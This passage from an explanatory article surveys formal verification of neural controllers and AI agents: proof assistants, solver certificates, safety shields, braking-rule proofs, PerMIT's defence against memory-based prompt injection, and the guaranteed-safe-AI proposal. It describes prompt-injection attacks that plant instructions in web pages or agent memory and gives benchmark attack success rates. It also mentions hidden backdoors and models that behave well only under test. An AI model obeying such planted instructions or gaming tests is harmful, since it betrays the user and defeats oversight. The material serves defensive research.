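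For training, the compiler turns the same specification into a loss function that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. In DL2, one of the available translations, an inequality a ≤ b becomes the penalty max(a − b, 0), which is zero exactly when the inequality holds. Gradient descent can then reduce the penalty at sampled inputs. This makes a successful proof more likely but doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies the specification, so Marabou still has to check it.

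The last output is Agda code that declares the network as a function without defining it, and states Φ as a fact about that function. Whenever someone checks the Agda file, Vehicle confirms that Marabou has verified the specification. Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, too often to run Marabou each time, so Vehicle stores the result with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file. If anyone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new version.

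This arrangement requires trusting both Marabou and part of the compiler. Agda does not check Marabou's reasoning, so a bug in Marabou could make the theorem about the car false. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the compiler preserves the specification's meaning when it produces loss functions and verifier queries, but they have not proved this for the Agda code it exports.

### Other proof assistants, and a medical device

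At first Vehicle could export only to Agda, which suited few people who verify physical systems. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the industrial proof assistant Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. The compiler now translates a specification into an intermediate language first, so supporting another proof assistant takes little new code. The researchers proved the theorem about the car in all four proof assistants.

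The choice of proof assistant matters because a proof about the physical world needs a library of the right mathematics. The car moves in discrete steps, but engineers describe most machines with differential equations. Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq's libraries for mathematical analysis to verify a continuous-time model of a medical device with a neural controller. The guarantee has no time limit, and they believe it is the first of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. Automatic tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a bounded period and slow down quickly as that period grows.

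Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already obtained guarantees without a time limit by splitting the problem in a similar way. They used one tool for the network and another, KeYmaera X, for the physics, then joined the two results with an argument on paper. No machine checked that the property proved of the network was the one assumed in the physics proof. Vehicle is meant to remove the need for that argument on paper.

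### TorchLean: running and proving the same network

TorchLean brings the network itself into Lean. A user writes a model much as in PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication or ReLU. Training, bound propagation and proofs all refer to this graph. By contrast, exporting a PyTorch model to a verifier's format can change a small detail, such as how a layer pads the edge of an image, and the verifier may then certify the wrong function.

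The type of each array in the graph (a tensor) includes its shape and its kind of number. Operations are defined without fixing the kind of number, so the same graph can be evaluated over real numbers or over intervals. For the network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), real inputs of ½ and ¼ give ½. Intervals from 0 to 1 for both inputs give the range from −1 to 2, which is the result of interval bound propagation. Each operation needs a proof that its interval version encloses its real version. A general theorem can then extend these proofs to whole graphs, one node at a time.

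George and colleagues have proved that translating a program into a graph preserves its results, but so far only for a restricted class of programs. The graph also cannot contain loops whose number of iterations depends on the data. An agent keeps calling its model until a task is finished, so it would have to be ordinary Lean code wrapped around the graph, with its own proof.

Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are of little use in proofs because the kernel has no definition of them. George and colleagues wrote their own bit-level definition of standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, including infinities and positive and negative zero. They proved that its basic operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. Users can then prove limits on how much rounding error builds up across a network. They must still assume that their processor follows the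 definition.

### A theorem about backpropagation

Training relies on backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the output changes with each input and weight. Some proofs rely on it too, for example when an engineer has to show that a measure of a robot's instability always decreases. TorchLean contains a proof that the algorithm is correct:

backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s.

Here ⟦G⟧ is the function the graph computes, D⟦G⟧(x) is the matrix of its partial derivatives at x, the superscript T means the transpose, and s assigns a weight to each output. With a single output and s = 1, the right-hand side is the gradient.

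In the small network, at x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ¼, both ReLUs have positive inputs and pass derivatives through unchanged. Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output and sends 1 to the first ReLU and −1 to the second. Since x₁ feeds both with weight 1, it receives 1 − 1 = 0. Since x₂ feeds the first with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, it receives 1 + 1 = 2. The gradient (0, 2) is correct because y = 2x₂ in this region.

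The theorem assumes that every operation in the graph has a correct derivative rule. This fails for ReLU at 0, where the function has a corner, so George and colleagues prove a version that applies only away from such points. In the example, this version does not apply where x₁ = x₂. They have proved the rules for matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax and basic attention, among others, but not for pooling or for the masked attention blocks that make up language models such as GPT. The theorem is also about exact real numbers, so it does not bound the rounding error in a gradient computed during training.

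### What TorchLean has verified so far

The case studies are small. One is a classifier with a single linear layer for 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and a Lean program certified 318 of them as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each pixel. Checking took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image.

On 30 VNN-COMP-style problems about networks that read larger digits, TorchLean's interval bounds proved none and its version of CROWN proved 6. An outside implementation of α-CROWN found bounds strong enough for 13 in roughly half the time, but those would count as proofs only after Lean had recomputed the bounds node by node. George and colleagues describe the 6 proofs as verified by Lean. However, their program used the machine's own floating-point numbers for speed, and Lean's kernel can't prove anything about those numbers, so the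 results depend on the compiled program and the processor as well as on Lean's logic.

Another case study measures how much exact rules for arithmetic slow down training. One stage in training a robot controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's definition of 32-bit numbers, some 80,000 times as long. That is too slow for training a large network, so TorchLean can also call fast GPU code, none of which has been proved correct. This code includes the kernels (GPU programs, unrelated to Lean's kernel) for matrix multiplication, convolution, pooling, Fourier transforms, softmax, normalisation and attention, which do nearly all the computation in a modern network. For FlashAttention, a widely used fast way to compute attention, George and colleagues prove that its mathematical description equals ordinary attention, but they can only test whether the GPU program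 follows that description.

### Certificates for a solver's answer

Both projects would be more reliable if a proof assistant could check a solver's answer independently. A proof is harder to check than a counterexample because it may cover thousands of cases. Farkas' lemma provides short evidence for each case. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, we can always multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them so that every variable cancels and a plainly false statement remains. The multipliers for inequalities must not be negative, since a negative number would reverse the inequality.

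In the small network, take the case x₁ ≤ x₂, where y = x₁ + x₂. Denying that y ≥ 0, together with the limits on the inputs, gives these constraints:

x₁ + x₂ < 0, −x₁ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0.

Adding them gives 0 < 0, so the multipliers (1, 1, 1) show that the case is impossible. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is 2x₂, and the opposite of the claim is 2x₂ < 0. Adding −x₂ ≤ 0 twice gives 0 < 0 again, with the multipliers (1, 0, 2). The certificate is one case split and two short lists of numbers. A solver may need a long search to find these numbers, but anyone can check them with a few multiplications and additions.

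Marabou has been able to write certificates like this since 2022, as a tree with a split at each branching point and a list of multipliers at each leaf. The original checker was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic and had not itself been proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes a replacement written in Imandra, which can both run a program and prove theorems about it, and which computes with exact numbers.

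If the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At each leaf, any solution would make the weighted sum of the constraints true, but the checker has confirmed that this sum is false. At each split, no solution is lost, because every ReLU is in either its zero case or its positive case. The proof needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. The harder half, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, affects whether Marabou can produce a certificate, and a wrong certificate fails the check.

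Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 certificates for two small networks, and it accepted all of them.

| Network | ReLUs | Certificates | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Proved checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The times are averages per query. The proved checker takes more than four times as long as the search, although checking should be much faster, as it is in C++. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures that simplify proofs but slow the program. They expect better data structures to reduce the slowdown.

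More seriously, the test left out one of Marabou's main techniques. Marabou normally uses each ReLU to tighten the bounds on nearby values, a step it needs for larger networks. The new checker includes code for this step, but nobody has yet proved that code correct. Marabou also produces no certificates for networks with smooth activation functions.

### The meaning of a query

The theorem about the checker starts from a table of linear constraints that Marabou has built from the network file. If Marabou misread the file, the certificate could be valid and still describe the wrong network. Ruling that out requires an exact definition of what the file and the query mean.

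The first version of VNN-LIB, the common format for queries, did not define queries mathematically, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants of the format. For version 2.0, Roy and colleagues define a query as the mathematical statement that, for the given networks, some input makes all the assertions true. They have written the whole standard in Agda, which checks that the standard's parts fit together. The format's type rules reject an index outside a tensor's shape and a comparison between a 16-bit and a 32-bit number.

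The network files are a harder problem because their format, ONNX, has no formal definition and keeps changing. A working group has been preparing a definition for part of the format since 2024, with no release date. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what a definition of ONNX would have to supply and building the standard on that list. They also let a query declare its numbers as "real", which permits a solver to ignore rounding and records that the answer may be wrong for the running network. The Agda version contains no proofs about any solver or network yet, but future proofs about solvers can use it as an exact reference.

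### What the types contribute

In the car example, different parts of the argument have very different support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The controller takes two readings and returns one number | Type checking |
| The trained network satisfies Φ | Marabou's search |
| A car whose controller satisfies Φ stays on the road | A proof written in Agda |
| The exported Agda statement means the same as the Vehicle specification | Trust in the exporter |
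| The wind and the sensor stay within their limits | Measurement |

Type checking is immediate and needs no search, but it settles only the simplest claim. Types could also keep units apart. If metres and rescaled readings had different types, the compiler would reject any mixture of them. Vehicle has a single type for real numbers, so it doesn't do this, and readers have to infer from the definitions that 3.25 is a distance in metres. Claims about what a trained network does across a whole region of inputs depend on the weights and so need a solver, but neither a solver nor a type system can establish how strong the wind is.

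One objection to this view is that types add nothing to what solvers can prove, which is correct on a narrow reading. Daggitt and colleagues state that Vehicle cannot verify any specification that Marabou could not. If a user writes a specification that Marabou cannot handle, such as one that multiplies variables, Vehicle rejects it and uses its type checker to show where the problem is, which helps when a specification runs to more than 300 lines. TorchLean's own bounds prove less than the outside solver's.

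The better defence is that people want a theorem about the whole system, not about the number 0.09375. Marabou can show that a network satisfies Ξ, but it cannot state that a car stays on the road for ever. Agda can state and prove that, but only if someone supplies the fact that the network satisfies Ξ. The theorem about the medical device also needs both tools. On this point the case for a common language seems convincing, though both examples are small, and Daggitt and colleagues call theirs a toy.

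It is less clear how much dependent types contribute. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't have them, yet the proof about the car succeeded in both. Vehicle uses dependent types to catch mismatched dimensions, but mainly uses them internally to translate specifications between tools and produce error messages. The examples depend more on having a proof assistant of some kind and a single specification that every tool shares.

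The other claimed advantage of this approach, that it leaves less to trust, is still mostly unrealized. The current theorem about the car relies on Agda, Vehicle's exporter and all of Marabou. Certificates could remove the need to trust Marabou, which would be useful given how many verifiers produced wrong or invalid answers in the 2026 competition. But Vehicle does not use them yet, and the proved checker has handled networks of at most 137 ReLUs, less than half the number in an ACAS Xu network.

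Composition also needs a Φ strong enough to guarantee the whole system's safety and simple enough for a solver to prove. For the car, a few lines of algebra yield one. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not easily extend to vision or language, where people cannot say precisely what a correct output is.

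## The view that the network can stay unproved inside a proved system

Engineers can limit the harm an incorrect output does even if nobody can say precisely what a correct one is. A lift has a mechanical brake that grips the rails when the cabin moves too fast, whatever the control software does. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Ufuk Topcu and others apply the same idea to learned systems. They add a small component, called a shield, that checks each action the system proposes and replaces any that would break a specification. They prove the shield correct, but not the network.

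This makes the proof much easier. Verifying a network tends to take more work as the network grows, whereas the work of building a shield depends on the specification and a simplified model of the environment. The same shield works whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion, and retraining the network doesn't require a new proof.

### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in whenever the inlet valve is open. A learning program operates the valve and tries to keep the water at levels where heating takes little energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Part of the specification, in a logic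 with operators for time, is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. The last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps.

The engineer also supplies a model of the tank, which here consists of the limits on the flows. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. In each round, one player picks a change in the water level that the model permits, and the other picks a valve setting. The algorithm looks for the states from which the valve's player can avoid a violation for ever:

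W₀ = the states that satisfy the specification

Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ from which, however the level changes, some valve setting leads to a state in Wₙ

Each pass removes states from which a violation has become unavoidable. A finite model has finitely many states to remove, so the process stops. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in this region.

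For example, a tank at 94 litres with the valve closed is still safe, but opening the valve would commit the program to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank to 100. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed above 93 litres. It also prevents the program from closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

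Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification always holds if the tank behaves as modelled, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some tank that fits the model and all observations so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the program did next.

In the experiments, shields did not make learning worse and often sped it up. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield that made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out did not change the learning program's performance. The shield has to stay in place after training because the program may never learn to avoid the actions the shield corrects.

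The main drawback is the need for a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because nobody can tell which actions are dangerous in a given state without knowing roughly what they lead to. If the real tank fills faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

### A braking rule

A car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so its shield is easier to write as a formula than as a list of states. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². A learned controller requests an acceleration every 0.5 seconds, and its latest request is 2 m/s². In half a second, the car would cover 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres and reach 11 m/s. It would then need 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows the acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 17.35 metres away.

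Otherwise the car brakes at once and stops in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the shield rejects the request and the car stops with 5 metres to spare. If the obstacle is 9 metres away, no controller can prevent a crash, so the shield has to keep the car out of such states.

For a car with speed v, maximum acceleration A, braking power b and at most T seconds between decisions, the shield allows the controller's request if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

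d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove that a car with this rule never passes the obstacle's position while moving. The logic in their title is the work of André Platzer, who designed it for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. By 2012 it had supported proofs about highway traffic, elevators and surgical robots, according to his survey *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012). The claim about the car has the form

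init → [(env; ctrl; plant)\*] guarantee.

In each round, env picks any position for the obstacle from which the car can still stop, and any request within the controller's limits. Then ctrl applies the rule, and plant moves the car according to the differential equations x′ = v and v′ = a for at most T seconds. The star means that the round can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the guarantee holds after every possible run. Because env can pick any such request, the proof covers every controller, including a neural network that nobody understands.

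The proof uses induction with a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every round. Here the invariant is that the car has room to stop, d ≥ v²/(2b). If the shield allows a request, the inequality leaves enough room even after T seconds of full acceleration. If it brakes instead, the distance to the obstacle shrinks at rate v, and so does the stopping distance, whose derivative is 2v × (−b)/(2b) = −v. A car that had room to stop therefore still has it. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checked the argument for all positive values of A, b and T, with no limit on the length of the drive.

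*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) shows that a proof of this kind can succeed for a dangerous controller if the loop invariant is too weak. For example, a controller might check only whether the car will reach the obstacle in the next half second. If the car is 10 metres away and moving at 10 m/s, the controller accelerates, and half a second later the car is 4.75 metres from the obstacle but needs 12.1 metres to stop. In the next round, however, env picks a new position for the obstacle, and the model assumes that the car can still stop before it, which in effect moves the obstacle out of the way. The proof therefore succeeds with the weak invariant that the car has not yet passed the obstacle, but correctly fails with the stronger invariant d ≥ v²/(2b).

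### Proving that a neural controller keeps to the rule

A shield that often overrides the controller gives passengers an unpleasant ride. If the network always followed the braking rule, the shield would never have to override it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns the rule into a condition that a network verifier can check in advance.

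The method starts from a control envelope, a proved rule that leaves the controller free to choose among safe actions. A formula derived from the proof describes exactly which actions the envelope permits in each state. The verifier then looks for a state that satisfies the loop invariant but in which the network picks a forbidden action. If no such state exists, the network can replace the envelope, and the safety proof still holds for an unlimited period of operation.

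Most network verifiers cannot handle this query because it contains squares such as v² and many nested alternatives. In Teuber and colleagues' main case study, expanding the alternatives naively could produce up to 39 trillion queries. They reduced this to about 19,000 by grouping cases that share the same inputs. They replace curved boundaries with straight ones, which can produce false alarms, and then check each alarm exactly. Since a ReLU network is linear on each small region, this exact check involves only the network's few inputs instead of all its neurons.

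For a cruise controller that follows another car, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove safety or list every region where safety fails. The main case study was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each has 270 ReLUs, the most that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They tested eight networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot might already be following. The tests covered cases where the other aircraft flies level and left out the networks' "clear of conflict" advice.

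Two of the eight networks were safe. For the other six, the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions containing counterexamples. In one of these, a pilot who has been told to climb is then told to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two safe networks also failed when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. Another network, trained to steer an airship in gusty wind, performed very well in tests but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space.

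These failures are a good argument for shields. A shield based on the same envelope could reject the bad advice immediately, whereas a failed offline proof only shows engineers that they have to retrain the network or provide a fallback. An offline proof is better when it succeeds, because nothing then has to override the network during a flight.

### From cars to tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, and a shield can check each call before the tool runs. The shield's policy can use the same logic as the water tank example. For example, G(pay(x) → approved(x)) requires that the agent never pay an invoice x that nobody has approved.

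Such policies can be easier to enforce than a braking rule. A car can reach a state in which a crash is unavoidable, so its shield has to look ahead. An agent can usually refrain from making a payment, so its shield needs only the proposed call and a record of earlier approvals. It has to look ahead only when a call creates a commitment, as opening the valve did.

The harder problem is that the same call can be harmless or harmful depending on where its contents came from. Sending an email is fine if the user supplied the address, but not if the address came from hidden instructions on a web page to forward the user's files. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A policy that only lists permitted tools does not stop it, because the agent is allowed to send email.

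Information-flow control deals with this by labelling data according to its source and tracking the labels. The classic guarantee is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that two runs with the same trusted inputs have the same protected behaviour even when their untrusted inputs differ, so untrusted data cannot influence that behaviour. This is too strict for most agents, since a user who asks for a phone number from the web wants untrusted data to affect the result. Practical systems therefore allow endorsement, in which someone inspects a piece of untrusted data and approves it for use.

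### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that keep a memory between sessions. Memory makes prompt injection worse because an agent can store a malicious instruction and act on it weeks later. PerMIT treats only what the user types or approves as trusted, and everything from tools, web pages and files as untrusted.

It uses two language models. One, the protected model, plans and calls tools but cannot read untrusted memory. The other, the reader, searches that memory but has no tools. When the reader finds something, the protected model receives only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.

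Suppose the user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to her sister. The protected model asks for the number, receives a handle, and calls the email tool with the sister's address and the handle. PerMIT then looks up the content and displays it at a gate, with its source and the user's request. If the content is the phone number, the user approves it and the email goes out. If the reader has picked up a malicious instruction instead, the user can reject it. Another language model can make this decision in the user's place.

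Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, covers tools that the designers have marked as sensitive, such as the email tool. Every value that reaches such a tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, is a form of noninterference that allows for endorsement. For any two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the same typed inputs, starting point, timing and random choices,

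DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the record of everything displayed for approval and the decisions made, and Beh is everything the protected model does. Untrusted text can therefore influence the model only through what appears at the gate. Both theorems hold for any language model and any attack that goes through the memory interface, because the proofs don't depend on how the model reasons.

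### What Lean checked

Lean has checked both theorems for a single user and for runs of any length. According to Jiang and colleagues, the proofs have no gaps and use only two of Lean's standard axioms. Writing the proofs in Lean revealed mistakes in the specification, which the team corrected. The Lean files will become public only when the paper is published, so outsiders have to request them until then.

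Some results are proved only on paper, including those about approving several items together as part of a longer run. The same is true of an extension in which users share approvals, and an item becomes available to everyone once it has enough. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the approvals each person had to give by 38%. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a malicious item has a less than 0.9% chance of passing per attempt, but this depends on assumptions about how often reviewers spot malicious content.

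The proofs also assume that PerMIT labels data correctly, never changes stored data and displays it faithfully. Lean checked a mathematical model of the program that enforces these rules, so a bug in the running program could still let an attack through.

Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value intends to use it with that tool. Approval doesn't establish that the content is true, and it applies regardless of the purpose, the time or the other values in the call. If a user approves a document for one email and an address for another, the agent may later send that document to that address without asking. The theorem still holds, even though the user never agreed to that combination. It prevents unapproved values from reaching sensitive tools, but approved actions can still be unwise.

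### Tests and related systems

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's memory and triggers them in a later session. Each cell in the table shows the average score on seven memory abilities, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded. The first two result columns are for agents with ordinary memory search.

| Model | No defence | "Provable policy" defence | PerMIT, approving everything | PerMIT, same model decides |
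|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86%, 0% | 47%, 0% | 97%, 0% | 93%, 0% |
| GLM-5 | 73%, 10% | 53%, 0% | 93%, 10% | 88%, 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68%, 80% | 48%, 0% | 91%, 10% | 91%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99%, 20% | 67%, 0% | 89%, 0% | 83%, 0% |

No attack succeeded once a model made the decisions at the gate, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because there were few attacks left to stop. Claude resisted every attack even without a defence, and at most 10% of attacks got through when the gate approved everything. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who adapt their text to fool the model at the gate.

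The scores also do not isolate the loss caused by the gate, because PerMIT's reader finds stored information differently from ordinary search. The last two columns give a better comparison, and there the stricter gate lowers scores by up to 6 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the amount of work for human users.

Jiang and colleagues describe other recent systems that make different trade-offs. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted data away from the planning model and attaches permissions to values. They left formal verification for later, and the tested versions of CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a separate benchmark of changing tasks. FIDES, by Manuel Costa and colleagues, has a formal model with a noninterference guarantee and lets a separate model extract limited facts from untrusted text.

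Yedidel Louck's TMA-NM is closest to PerMIT because it protects memory and has some machine-checked support. Each approval in TMA-NM covers one action and expires after use. This avoids PerMIT's problem with unintended combinations, but the user has to approve an action every time the agent repeats it. TMA-NM also lets untrusted memory influence what the agent tells the user, which PerMIT restricts. PerMIT's Lean proofs cover runs of any length. TMA-NM's machine checks cover models of limited size, and Louck argues by hand that the result extends to larger ones.

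### Too much caution

Critics object that provable rules are too cautious to be useful, and the results in the "Provable policy" column support this objection. That defence stopped every attack in those tests, but it lowered the average score by between 20 and 39 percentage points, and every model completely lost at least one of the seven abilities.

Some of this caution is unnecessary, because the braking rule assumes maximum acceleration even when the controller has requested only coasting. Selvaraj and colleagues also prove a more permissive rule that uses the requested acceleration. At 10 m/s, coasting for half a second takes 5 metres and stopping takes another 10, so the permissive rule allows coasting from 15 metres away instead of 17.35.

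Permissive rules are easier to get wrong. Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s, is 0.11 metres from the obstacle, and its controller requests braking at 4 m/s². If we put −4 in place of A in the original inequality, the required distance is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1 metres, so the shield approves the request. But the car needs 1²/(2 × 4) = 0.125 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The formula is wrong here because it treats the car as rolling backwards after it stops, which would happen before the half second is over. Selvaraj and colleagues found this case during their analysis and added a separate condition for it.

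A shield can also be cautious because it lacks information. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) examines a set of published driving rules and proves that the safe distance is already as short as possible, because any shorter distance allows a sequence of events in the model that ends in a collision. Shortening it safely would therefore require better information about the road or the other cars.

A shield can collect some of that information as it runs. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield starts with a worst-case limit on an unknown influence and tightens it using measurements. Suppose a downhill slope could reduce the car's braking by up to 2 m/s², from 5 to 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car must then allow 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 metres to stop. If the car measures a loss of only 0.5 m/s² at its current position, and the loss can grow by at most 0.03 m/s² per metre, the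 loss will not exceed 1 m/s² before the car stops, so the car needs to allow only 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. The safety proof covers all such measurements in advance, so nobody has to redo it while the car is driving.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Another objection is that a shield prevents only the violations that someone thought to specify. The braking rule, for example, does not mention the car behind, so a shield that brakes hard to avoid an obstacle could cause a rear-end collision, and the theorem would still be true.

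One reply is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not. In Action Integrity, a sensitive tool accepts only typed or approved values, so the designers did not have to predict every malicious instruction. This is an advantage over filters that try to recognise attacks.

The list still depends on people's judgement about which tools are sensitive. PerMIT lets the agent write its own web searches, because asking the user to approve every search would make the agent tedious to use. But a search can reveal private information, such as a password the user typed earlier, and Action Integrity doesn't prevent the agent from including it. Jiang and colleagues offer a stricter option that applies the exact-value check to these tools too, which means asking the user for approval more often.

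## The view that an AI's effects should be guaranteed against a model of the world

Whether an agent's web search gives away a secret depends on who sees the query and what they do with it. A rule about the search alone cannot express this, because the harm happens later, in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) therefore want proofs about an AI system's effects, which require a mathematical model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, a developer of the verifier Reluplex.

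Dalrymple and colleagues base their case on the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer can hide a backdoor in a network so well that finding it without the trigger is computationally infeasible. A system that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only during the test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. They argue that developers of AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should have to meet standards at least as strict.

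### Three parts and a number

A guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes what could happen after each action. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier establishes how likely the system is to stay within them. In the simplest case, the target for a plan π is

P(violation | π) ≤ δ, for every P in M.

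Here M is the world model, "violation" means events break the specification, and δ is the highest risk people will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose δ by collective deliberation.

M is a set of probability distributions because modellers face two kinds of uncertainty. They can assign a probability to an event whose odds they can estimate, such as a pump failing. When they can't estimate the odds, as with what a particular person will do next, they can list the possibilities and require the bound to hold for all of them. This makes the model more conservative, but they don't have to predict human behaviour precisely.

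The model may also be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, and the model has at most an ε chance of failing at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Approving a system for a short period and then verifying it again therefore gives a stronger guarantee than approving it indefinitely.

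The definition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it also covers risk estimates that are certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
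| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models from science | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks recognising human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
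| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, searching the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
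| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the chance of failure, possibly 0 |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The paper treats only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. A formal proof does not need level 10, because people can trust a short checking program without reading the proof it checks.

The shielded hot-water tank already has all three parts. Its specification is at level 3 and its verifier is at level 9. The verifier ranks that high because a proof shows that no permitted flow can violate the specification, so the probability of failure is 0 relative to the model. The new aim is to do the same in much larger and less predictable environments. The paper's examples range from translating programs between languages to stabilising the climate, but some of the specifications are not yet in a form that a verifier could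 use. The one for a medical agent, for example, is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments.

World models are also hard to obtain. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft or a self-driving car, and Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at level 4 or 5. That rating seems generous, since experts usually check these models against measurements rather than derive them from physics. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machines to do much of the modelling. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which assigns a probability to each outcome by making random choices. People could then read and correct the program. Another approach, which Bengio favours, trains a neural network to generate many theories, each roughly in proportion to its probability given the data. The generated theories then reflect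 how much uncertainty remains.

Deriving a model from fundamental physics would be more reliable but would require an enormous amount of computation, and it would still not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that only observation can reveal.

### A plan and its certificate

For example, suppose a hospital wants to build up its stock of a medicine before winter and asks an AI to plan deliveries for the next 30 days. The hospital has 5 crates and room for 40. According to the world model, under the proposed plan the stock will rise or fall by one crate each day, and the chance of a fall is at most ¼, regardless of what happened on earlier days. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of running out during the 30 days.

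The AI submits its plan with a certificate, which here is the formula V(s) = 3⁻ˢ, where s is the number of crates. V works as a risk score. It equals 1 when no crates are left and gets smaller as the stock grows. A checking program confirms that

V(0) = 1,

¼V(s − 1) + ¾V(s + 1) = ¾ × 3⁻ˢ + ¼ × 3⁻ˢ = V(s),

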